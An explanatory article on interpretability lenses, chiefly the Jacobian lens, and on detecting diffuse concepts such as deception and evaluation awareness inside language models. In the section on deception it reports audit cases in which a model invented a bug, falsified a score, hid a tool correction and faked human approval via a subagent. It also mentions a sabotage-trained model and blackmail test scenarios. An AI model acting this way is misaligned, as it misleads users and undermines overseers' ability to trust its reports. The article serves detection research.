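# Finding the sets of tokens that together encode abstract concepts such as deception in language models

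## How a model's internal state is read as a list of words

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. One of its aims is to detect things that a language model represents internally but never writes down, such as an intention to mislead the user. Several methods translate a model's internal state into a ranked list of words, and they work best when a concept has its own word, such as "spider". No single word reliably stands for deception, misalignment or awareness of being tested, so researchers who look for these concepts tend to find either scattered related words ("fake", "secretly", "fraud") or nothing. Measuring such a concept therefore requires identifying which words belong together and treating them as a set.

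Much of the direct evidence comes from one long paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, July 2026). The researchers introduced a method they call the Jacobian lens and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. Outside researchers have since tried it on open models, with mixed results.

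### Tokens, layers and directions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words usually have their own token. Other words are split into several tokens. For Claude, "blackmail" begins with the token "black".

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position in the text, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, usually made up of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads it and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the MLP, a small neural network, works on one position at a time. The value of the vector at one layer and one position is called an activation. At the first layer, an activation encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the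 last layer, the model rescales the vector (normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which is fixed and has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

So the model itself converts the vector into words only at the very end. Everything before that is numbers without labels.

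Researchers mostly look for concepts as directions in the space of activations. The working assumption is that adding a vector along a concept's direction strengthens the concept and removing it weakens the concept. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who reviewed the Anthropic paper at Anthropic's request, explains in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* why a model might represent concepts this way. Given the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the token "Jordan", along with "Chicago" and other facts stored about him, before it reaches the words "plays the sport of". Many later computations might need "basketball", both for Jordan and for other players, so it is efficient to write it along one consistent direction that all of them can read. Nanda adds that if only one circuit writes a concept and only one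 other circuit reads it, the pair may not use the shared direction, which matters for any attempt to detect hidden concepts.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to read an earlier activation is to treat it as if it were the last one. The *logit lens* applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

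The top of the resulting list shows which tokens the model would favour if every later layer added nothing. The method needs no training. *J-Space* (2026), a walk-through on Hugging Face, tried it on Google's Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue sensibly, the model has to connect webs to spiders and spiders to legs. The lower layers produced filler words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

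The logit lens can be unreliable on early layers because training fits $W_U$ to final-layer states, and an earlier layer may store "spider" along a different direction than the last layer does. Oliver's Notes' *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* describes this as a mismatch rather than missing information, since the content may well be there in a form that the final readout cannot extract. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that the logit lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

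The *tuned lens* applies an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) to a layer's internal state before the unembedding. Researchers train a separate map for each layer so that its readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. A map can meet that target by predicting the final answer from early hints, and Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens therefore tends to show the output and skip the unstated intermediate steps of a problem.

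The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, also puts one matrix per layer in front of the unembedding, but it takes the matrix from cause and effect inside the model. Start with a single prompt. Nudge the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount, and the final-layer state shifts slightly at that position and at every later position $t'$, because attention carries the change forward. For small enough nudges the shift is proportional to the nudge, and a matrix holds the proportions. This matrix is the Jacobian:

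$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Each entry gives the change in one number of the final state per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. The next step is to average this matrix over source positions, over target positions at or after the source, and over many prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

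Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens each, from text that resembles pretraining data. (Their default lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 actually measures the shift at the last layer but one, since including the final block sometimes added noisy tokens to the list.) The outcome is one square matrix per layer, which then stands in for all the layers after $\ell$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

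Sorting these scores gives the readout, the ranked list of tokens for that activation. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Most of the computation goes into $J_\ell$, which takes one backward pass per prompt for every dimension of the residual stream, though the passes run in batches. After that, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer. *Jacobian Lens*, a repository on Hugging Face, has ready-made lenses for several models.

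A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with the particular use that prompt makes of the concept. Suppose an activation carries "lightning". In a weather report it may raise the score of "lightning" as the next word, in a poem the score of a rhyme, and in a multiple-choice question the score of the letter B. The last two effects are specific to their prompts, and averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts tends to remove them. The effect that recurs across contexts remains, which is that the activation makes the word "lightning" more likely at some point. A high rank in the readout therefore indicates what the model could say if the occasion arose, whether or not it is about to say it. Including later positions also shifts the readout towards what the model could say eventually. Nanda reads the paper's variants as showing that most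 of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on future tokens, although the paper describes its results as fairly consistent across variants.

On the Gemma prompt above, the J-lens brought up "Spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first at layers 22 to 24, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar. Gurnee and colleagues systematically compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the input nor the output. The J-lens recovered the concept more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets and substantial on the other four. Averaging over ten prompts was enough for the J-lens to beat both. It was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which Gurnee and colleagues consider an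 advantage.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens scored below the logit lens at all 11 layers tested, and that the gap remained after a correction for how common each token is. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the structure they describe scales with model size, so GPT-2 may be too small for the method to be useful. The result is still a reason to check the lens on each new model before trusting it.

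There is also a theoretical question about what the averaged matrix means. Nanda contrasts it with linear regression, which would predict the final state from the fact that the model is in a basketball context and so drag in everything that goes with basketball. A Jacobian only tracks what an infinitesimal bit more of "basketball" would cause, which leaves no room for further associations. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, complicate this. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, they show, the average Jacobian would exactly equal the regression slope:

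$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f$ is the map from an activation to the average of the final states that follow it. On that account, the J-lens is itself a kind of regression. But the proof assumes that the later states depend only on this one activation, while in a transformer they also depend on the rest of the text. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they use a similar argument for a different purpose. The proof also assumes that activations are Gaussian, which real ones are not. So Nanda's distinction probably survives in a weaker form. Yan and colleagues' more practical finding is that, on the open model Qwen3-8B, the error from treating the later layers as linear and the error from non-Gaussian activations were both larger in layers further from the output. They also found that a small minority of position pairs dominates the average,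 and that building the lens from only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects improved its readouts.

### J-lens vectors, the J-space and the workspace layers

The J-lens also assigns every token a direction of its own. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, written as a column, then the *J-lens vector* of that token at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{\ell,w} = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

To first order, and on average over contexts, a token's direction $u_w$ is the one in which a small push raises the token's score most, as *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) sets out. The normalisation step divides all scores by the same positive number and softmax preserves their order, so tokens rank in order of the inner product of the activation with each token's direction, as *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out. This holds exactly only if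 $u_w$ includes the normalisation's fixed scaling. One inner product therefore measures how strongly a single word such as "fake" is present, without ranking the whole vocabulary.

*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) notes that one activation can give several tokens a high score partly because their J-lens vectors point in similar directions. The vocabulary also contains more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors can span the entire space. When they do, any activation can be written as a weighted sum of them in infinitely many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* at a layer as the set of activations that can be written as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of 25 vectors, rather than a subspace. Sparse decomposition approximately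 splits any activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

In the reported measurements, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance of activations beyond what random directions would capture, but it has a disproportionately large influence on what the model reports. To test this influence, researchers recorded a general-purpose vector for each of many concepts after the prompt "Tell me about" and the concept's name, then split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from some category and name it, and used each part in turn to replace the chosen item with another at all token positions. The J-space part, with a median of 6 to 7 percent of the variance, put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the remainder.

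The quality of a readout varies with depth. Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth and place the *workspace layers*, the band in which readouts name concepts, at roughly 38 to 92. Below this band the lists are mostly noise, and above it they switch to the next token. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top token was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. Several statistics of the readouts also change near the band's boundaries, including how sharply the scores peak on a few tokens and how long one token stays on top as the text proceeds.

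Most of those statistics come from the lens itself, so the lack of meaningful words in the first third of the model could mean either that nothing nameable is there or that the lens cannot read it. The error analysis by Yan and colleagues supports the second explanation to some extent, since the approximation is worst in those layers. An experiment that does not depend on the lens supports the first. It tracked the activation through the layers as the model processed blends of two country names. In early layers the activation changed in proportion to the blend, and from about layer 38 it stayed close to the activation for one country or the other. Later papers have mostly adopted the band as a convention. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same percentages to its own model, which gives layers 24 to 58, and *U-Space* (2026) reads every model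 at two-thirds of its depth. Neither choice is an independent test of where the band lies.

### Steering, ablation and swapping

A word's presence in a readout shows only that it can be read from the activation. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activation while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. They use three basic operations on an activation $h$ at one or more layers and positions.

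*Steering* adds a multiple of a token's vector, with $\alpha$ setting the strength and sign:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,v_w$$

*Ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along that vector:

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\langle v_w, h\rangle}{\langle v_w, v_w\rangle}\,v_w$$

*Swapping* exchanges two tokens and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Put the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute the activation's coordinates along them, $c = V^{\dagger}h$, where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Then exchange the two coordinates, an operation written $\sigma$, and put the difference back:

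$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

The method uses the pseudoinverse because the vectors overlap. An inner product with the vector for "Rugby" would also pick up some of "Soccer", while the pseudoinverse calculates how much each vector contributes to the activation.

In the paper's first example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and the activation was read at the colon just before the answer. "Soccer" ranked high in the readout, and the model answered "Soccer". If, to use invented numbers, the coordinates for Soccer and Rugby were 6 and 1, the swap would make them 1 and 6 and leave everything outside the plane of those two vectors unchanged. Applying the swap at all token positions made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories of this kind, swaps with J-lens vectors brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88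 percent of trials.

Steering shows the difference between what a model could say and what it is about to say. In another experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any it found. They added the vector for "lightning" throughout the user's message. The model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where the report was due.

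Swaps can also change the result of reasoning when the model doesn't write out the middle step. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal state changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Nanda, who reproduced some of this on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, finds these results among the most convincing in the paper. In some of his prompts, though, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the middle step. A less interesting explanation may therefore apply in those cases, which is that "France" and "Paris" share a general association with France and the model never takes two separate steps.

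He also expects the lens's imprecision to affect interventions more than readouts. If a J-lens vector is only roughly aligned with the direction the model uses, ablating it removes only part of the concept. Stronger negative steering can make up for that, but it also pushes the activation along the misaligned part of the vector.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Another common source of directions, which does not start from the vocabulary, is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on a large number of recorded activations. It learns a big dictionary of directions, called SAE features (a million in one that Gurnee and colleagues used), and rebuilds each activation as a sum of only a few of them. Features come without names, so someone has to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it most. They can capture things for which no word exists.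 For example, one feature in the Anthropic dictionary responds to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. Most features are of little use for reading off words. Among those that do more than drive the next token, only about 15 percent lined up closely with a small number of J-lens vectors, even at the layer where the share was highest.

### One vector per token

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it can only identify concepts that have a single-token name. Gurnee and colleagues list this first among its limitations. "Prompt injection" (an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads) appears as two entries, "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to connect. Other lenses work with whole words and phrases, for cases like this one and "blackmail".

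Some abstract concepts may map to tokens "much more diffusely", according to the paper, which would make them hard to read from the J-lens even if the model represents each one as a single direction. The paper does not measure this, but gives it as a suspected cause of some failures in its swap experiments. Those failures cluster where the original concept's vector was barely active before the swap. For example, swaps of number words in one set of tests never succeeded at ordinary strength, possibly because the model's working representation of a small number differs from the vector for that number's token. Nanda thinks a one-to-one match between concepts and tokens is highly unlikely. Many models write numbers one digit at a time, but he would still expect them to have a direction for twenty-two.

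*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the research, includes two readouts relevant to deception. The first comes from a model deliberately trained to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, its readout at the start of the response contained "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud". The second comes from an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read a staged scenario meant to tempt it into blackmail, and contained "fake" and "fictional". In the first readout, "fake" goes with a trained tendency to deceive the user, and in the second with the model's recognition that the scenario is a test, so a researcher cannot tell from that token alone which of the two is present.

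## Why one abstract concept can be spread over many tokens

A lens can only describe an activation in tokens. Developers choose the list of tokens before training, mainly by how often strings of characters occur in text, but the model forms concepts during training, so a concept may not match any single token. For example, a vocabulary is unlikely to have a token for an answer that is literally true but meant to mislead. The concept can then appear in the lens's readout as several tokens. This happens for different reasons, and a method that works for one may fail for another.

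### Models hold word meanings apart from tokens

A model can spread a concept over many tokens only if it represents the concept separately from those tokens. Research on how models copy text provides good evidence that they do this for ordinary words. Each layer's attention consists of many small units called heads, and some of these, the induction heads, help the model repeat a passage. They find the point in the first copy that matches the model's current position in the second, and raise the probability of the token that comes next in the first copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes another type of induction head, which copies whole words.

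To find these heads, the researchers used multi-token words such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They wrote a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then repeated the random string, stopping where "waxwing" should come next, and saved every attention head's output at that point. Next they took a prompt with a different first half, so that the model had nothing to copy from, and inserted one head's saved output. A head that copies single tokens should raise the probability of "w". The researchers looked for heads that raised the probability of "ax", the token after "w", because a head is unlikely to do that from this position unless it carries information about more than the next token.

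They found such heads, which they call concept induction heads, in all four open models they tested. When they used random tokens in place of a word, the largest effect was at least three times smaller, so the heads do not simply copy whatever tokens come next. Few of them are also among the heads that copy single tokens. A token induction head attends to the token it is about to copy, while a concept induction head attends to the last token of the word.

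Disabling the two types had different effects. In Llama-2-7b, the loss of the concept induction heads reduced accuracy at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but left verbatim copying intact. Without the token induction heads the model could no longer copy nonsense, though it could still translate. With 32 token induction heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied word for word, and Llama-3-8b turned a Python loop into an equivalent one-line expression. The meaning got through without the wording. (Disabling the token heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for words that are a single token.)

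The information in the concept heads also seems largely independent of language. Feucht and colleagues took these heads' output while Llama-2-7b was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the output of other heads, which carry the task, changed the language of the answer but not which word was translated.

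*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, a follow-up by Feucht, Wallace and Bau, used the same heads to test whether relations between words correspond to consistent directions in activations. If "capital of" is a consistent direction, subtracting the activation for "Greece" from the one for "Athens" and adding the one for "Canada" should give a result whose nearest word is "Ottawa". With raw activations from Llama-2-7b, this worked about 50 percent of the time at best. Multiplying the activations by a matrix built from the weights of the concept induction heads raised accuracy to about what the model achieves when a prompt asks it for the same capitals. A matrix built from the token induction heads raised accuracy on analogies of written form, such as "code" to "coding" and "dance" to "dancing", from around 30 percent to around 80. One activation therefore holds both what a word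 means and how it is written, and a linear map can separate the two.

These experiments on words and names make it plausible that a model has a direction for an abstract concept that doesn't coincide with any token's direction, but none of them tests a concept as abstract as deception.

### Words that the tokenizer splits

The simplest mismatch between concepts and tokens occurs when the word for a concept is more than one token long. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, at one position in a scenario that tempts Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the top J-lens entries were "black" and "ext", the second presumably the start of "extortion". On a question whose unstated middle step was photosynthesis, the closest J-lens entry was "phot". A reader who knows the scenario can guess the full words, but a program that searches readouts for suspicious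 words would miss "blackmail", because "black" on its own is an ordinary colour word.

Most names are spread over several tokens. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) counted tokens in a standard collection of sentences with labelled names and found that 87 percent of the names took two or more tokens, with a median of three. They then tested whether the model still represents the name as a unit. They took the activation at the last token of a name (at "tower" in "Eiffel tower", for example) and gave it to the model with no other context, together with a trained vector that prompts the model to write out the name. The best models reproduced up to 65 percent of names exactly, compared with 9 percent of random three-token sequences. Success with names depended more on how often the name occurred in training text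 than on how many tokens it had.

When the model could also see the original sentence, the best result rose to 93 percent. Morand and colleagues conclude that models do not in general store the whole name at its last token, since they can retrieve it from the text when needed.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on 126 multi-step questions whose unstated concept was one to four tokens long, and the share it recovered fell sharply as the word got longer. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens did not help. This is probably because "mail" only becomes a likely output once the model has written "black", so an activation that carries "blackmail" does little on average to make "mail" more likely. Interventions have the same problem. Swapping the vectors for "tch" and "beeth", the first tokens of Tchaikovsky and Beethoven, does not turn an answer about one composer into an answer about the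 other. Collecting the tokens of a split word into a set therefore does not solve the problem, and a lens that works with whole words or phrases is a better remedy.

### One meaning in several spellings and languages

A vocabulary can also have more than one token for the same concept. Common words usually have separate tokens with and without a capital letter, in the singular and the plural, and in several languages. A model that represents their shared meaning once will make all of these tokens more likely together.

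One SAE feature that Gurnee and colleagues examined responds to phrases about numerical constraints, including "strictly positive" and "in the range of 0, 1". When they applied the J-lens to the feature's direction, the top tokens included "limits", "Limit", "lím" and "limit". The scores were more sharply concentrated on a few tokens than for 99.9 percent of features. The model is generally not about to write "limit" in any form in the texts that activate the feature, so the spellings are different labels for one idea.

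The tokens for one concept can also come from different languages. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", its readouts contained the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. To redirect the answer to "long", the researchers swapped the English words "big" for "long" and "bigger" for "longer" at the same time. While Opus 4.5 was reading search results that an auditor had fabricated, its readout contained "fake", "fraud" and the Chinese character for "fake".

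This kind of spreading does little harm to detection, because the variants rise together and noticing any one of them is enough. But four spellings of "limit" in a readout are closer to one observation than to four, so a score that adds them up will give that meaning four times the weight of a meaning with only one spelling.

### Categories that appear through their members

A category sometimes shows up as tokens for its members, whether or not the category's name ranks high. In the citrus experiment, "lemon" sometimes appeared with "orange" among the top tokens while the model copied an unrelated sentence, and "fruit" appeared at intermediate layers.

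Gurnee and colleagues studied this more systematically with lists of 80 words separated by commas. At each comma they applied the J-lens and counted a list word as present if it reached the top 25 at any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far were present at a time, and that number stayed flat as the list went on. At any single layer it was one or two. When the words all came from one category, nearly the whole family of 80 was present within the first few items, including words that the model had not yet read. (A list of 25 obviously cannot hold 80 words. The count pools the workspace layers, and at a single layer the numbers were lower, with the same pattern.)

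In the individual readouts, a category builds up over several words. After the single word "shark", the readout already contained loosely associated words such as "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it contained mostly animals, including some that had not appeared in the input. When the input switched to colours, a single colour word was enough to push most of the animals out. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category took over the readout at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Individual words stayed in the readout long after the model had read them, as long as the category continued.

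The researchers think the model is attending to what the 80 items have in common, rather than recalling each one separately, and that it represents the category through the J-lens vectors of its members. The paper estimates that about 25 J-lens vectors are active at once, but several of those may together stand for one broader concept.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the J-lens includes effects on future tokens, so some of the unread words in a list of animals may appear because they could plausibly come next. That can't explain everything, because "swimming" is an odd word to expect after "shark", and the sentence in the citrus experiment didn't call for a fruit. Second, the count relies on ranks, which don't correct for overlap between vectors. If the vectors for animals share a component, anything that adds it raises the scores of all the animals at once. The readout would then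 look much the same whether the model represents the category as a collection of members or as a single direction that resembles all of them.

In both cases, words for particular deceptive acts, such as "fraud" and "trick", may be more prominent in a readout than "deception" itself, so a search for "deception" alone could miss the concept.

### Concepts without a short name

Some concepts have neither a word nor an obvious family of words. Gurnee and colleagues describe a test that comes close to this case. Opus 4.6 saw a reward function that favored even numbers, then a user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. The model answered 42. An automated investigator had to determine, among other things, whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal and whether it suspected an evaluation. The investigator could query the J-lens at any position and found readouts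 containing "reward", "contestant" and "rejection". It reported "weak, ambiguous evidence" that the model was aware of being evaluated.

The investigator scored an average of 4.5 out of 10 on the three claims about this transcript, while an investigator that used natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in sentences, scored 10. The comparison favours the autoencoders because the researchers took the correct answers from an earlier study that used them. The experiment cannot distinguish between two possible explanations for the gap. The model may have represented something like "this answer serves a goal that the user has not asked for", which the J-lens broke up into a few loosely related words, or the autoencoder's descriptions may have added content that was not in the activation.

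If the first explanation is right, this is the hardest kind of spreading to deal with. "Contestant" and "rejection" have unrelated definitions, so nobody would put them on a list of words to look for, and each is too common in other contexts to be informative on its own. Scattered readouts alone are a poor guide to such concepts, because many SAE features that only track syntax have them too.

### "Deception" may be several concepts

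English uses "deception" for acts that work in very different ways. A model may represent these acts separately, so there may not be a single concept to find.

The evidence on this is thin, and comes from four transcripts that Anthropic's researchers examined during the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. In each, the model did something dishonest or against the rules, and different words appeared:

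- **Inventing a bug.** The model failed to find a flaw in a codebase, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared on the verb "add", before any word to do with deception had occurred in the model's own text, and continued through the passage in which the model wavered between the fabrication and another honest attempt.
- **Falsifying a score.** Instead of improving a system's performance, the model edited the file that recorded it. "Manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values, and "realistic" in the sentence where it decided to make the edit.
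- **Overriding a tool.** A tool returned a wrong value, and the model replaced it with the correct one without telling the user. The words were "hiding" and "secret".
- **Approving itself.** The model had a subagent approve its own action and used the approval as if it came from a human. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

These cases involve fabricating, manipulating and concealing, but their vocabulary doesn't divide neatly along those lines. "Fake" appears in the readouts for two of the four cases, while the reported readouts for the silent override share no tokens with the others. A token set built from examples of fabrication could easily miss the silent override.

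The same readouts could also reflect a single concept of deception that is expressed in different words in different situations, just as "orange" might stand for citrus fruit in one context and "lemon" might in another. Some of the words may not concern deception at all. "Hiding" appeared before the tool returned its wrong value, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. A better test would be to derive a direction from many cases of fabrication and check whether it also responds to concealment. Until someone runs this test on the model in question, it seems safer to keep separate sets for separate kinds of deception, since they are easy to merge later and it is hard to notice when a merged set only works for one kind.

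### The arithmetic of a diffuse concept

How badly does spreading hide a concept? A simplified calculation gives some idea. Suppose a concept has a direction $c$ of length 1, which is an even sum of the directions $u_1, \dots, u_m$ of $m$ tokens. Each $u_i$ also has length 1, and any two of them have cosine $\rho$. The activation contains $c$ at 10 times the strength of the noise, where noise means everything else in the activation, and is equally large in every direction. In units of the noise, the average score of each token in the set is then

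$$10\,\langle u_i, c\rangle = 10\sqrt{\frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

If 25 tokens are orthogonal to one another, so that $\rho = 0$, each has an average score of $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$, or 2 standard deviations above the noise. Among 150,000 unrelated tokens with normally distributed scores, about 25 will exceed 3.6 by chance, so a token needs a score of roughly 3.6 to reach the top 25. A token with an average of 2 reaches that score between 5 and 6 percent of the time. The readout should therefore contain an average of about 1.4 of the 25 tokens, along with more than twenty irrelevant ones, and nearly a quarter of the time it will contain none of the 25.

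The concept can still be measured by adding up the 25 scores. The signal grows to $25 \times 2 = 50$, while the noise grows only to $\sqrt{25} = 5$ because independent errors partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio is 10, the same as at the start. But this only works if we already know which 25 tokens to include.

Now suppose that the token directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.3 between any two. Each token picks up part of the signal that belongs to the other 24, and its average score rises to about 5.7. Almost the whole set appears. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

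| Tokens in the set | Average score, orthogonal | Expected in top 25 | Average score, cosine 0.3 | Expected in top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 5.7 | 23 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 25 |

If the tokens' directions are orthogonal, the average token's score falls as the concept spreads over more tokens, and it drops below the cutoff beyond seven. If the directions overlap, the score never drops below $10\sqrt{0.3} \approx 5.5$, however many tokens there are. Synonyms and spelling variants, whose directions presumably overlap, are therefore easier to see in a readout than mixed sets of unrelated words, even when the model represents both concepts equally strongly. Researchers who choose token sets by looking at readouts will tend to find synonyms.

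Overlap also makes a readout look more convincing than it is. If 23 related words appear, they are weaker evidence than 23 independent words would be, because a chance fluctuation along their common component would raise all their scores. In the example with a cosine of 0.3, the noise in the sum of the 25 scores is about 14, compared with 5 for orthogonal tokens.

The assumption of equal weights also matters. Suppose one of 25 orthogonal tokens has a weight of 0.6 in the concept's direction and the other 24 share the rest evenly. That token scores 6 and almost always makes the list, while on average fewer than one of the others does. Someone reading the list would see a single word, perhaps "fake", and could easily mistake it for the whole concept. The strength of 10 is arbitrary too. At 20, more than half of the 25 orthogonal tokens would make the list.

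The least realistic assumption is that the noise is isotropic. In a real activation, much of this noise comes from other concepts, which push the scores of particular tokens far above the rest. An estimated 25 or so J-lens vectors are active in the workspace layers, so stronger concepts may already fill most of a top-25 list. A diffuse concept would then probably need a score well above 3.6 to appear in the list.

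## Choosing candidate tokens from word lists and readouts

Adding up token scores recovers a diffuse concept only if the researcher has already chosen which tokens to add. The researcher can list words that should go with the concept, or collect the tokens that appear in readouts when the concept should be present. Doing both is best, because a written list misses words its author didn't think of, and a collected list includes many unrelated tokens.

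### Stating the concept as a claim

"Deception" is too vague to collect tokens for, so it is better to start from a claim about the model that people can check against a given transcript, such as "it is about to present something false as true". This claim has two parts with different vocabularies. "False", "fake" and "invented" relate to the content being untrue, while "trick", "mislead" and "convince" relate to wanting the reader to believe it. A model writing a novel fits only the first part. Concealment words such as "hide" and "secretly" belong to a separate claim, that the model is leaving out something the user would want to know.

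Keeping a sublist for each part of the concept makes the result easier to interpret. If only the words for untrue content rank high, the model may be writing fiction or have recognised a test.

### Seed words and their variants

The next step is to write perhaps a dozen seed words for each part and look up how the model's tokenizer handles them. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for a word with and without a capital letter, and with and without a space in front of it, so "fake" can have four entries in the vocabulary. The 28 evaluation-awareness tokens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* include "mock" and "Mock", as well as fragments such as "fak", "hypoth" and "simul".

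Fragments can bring in unrelated meanings. "Experi", also among the 28, begins "experience" as well as "experiment", and "bench" can also mean a seat. A simple precaution is to list the common words that start with a fragment and drop the fragment if most are irrelevant.

Capitalised forms of a word can matter in their own right, and a case-sensitive search for the lowercase form will miss them. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it chose the option it had rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the readout right after the words that committed the model to that option, although the model went on to argue for the option in 88 percent of cases.

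Seeds also need translating, at least into the languages that have many tokens in the model's vocabulary. This matters most for models like Qwen, where a single Chinese token can stand for a phrase that takes several tokens in English.

### Collecting tokens from readouts

Researchers can find words that nobody thought to list by running the model on prompts where the claim should hold and recording the tokens that reach the top $k$ of the readout. The prompts should produce the state without naming it. Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can prime it almost as strongly as telling the model to think about it, so a prompt that contains "deceive" will probably produce deception words whether or not the model is deceiving anyone.

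Matched pairs of prompts help in choosing candidate tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a user reports taking Tylenol and adds that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 mg, a standard dose, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. At the word "is", long before the model's turn to reply, the readout for the standard dose contained "safely", "safe" and "maximum", while the readout for the overdose contained "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". The two prompts differ only in the dose, so the dose must account for the difference between the lists.

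The words in the readout also depend on the task. When the researchers asked for the next word of a passage set in the past, the model predicted words in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When they asked when the events took place, "past" appeared while the model read the same passage. Similarly, a model could act on a deceptive plan without any word for deception appearing in the readout. Asking the model to assess its own honesty might make such words appear, but they could also appear because the question mentions honesty, so the test needs a control that pairs the same question with an honest transcript.

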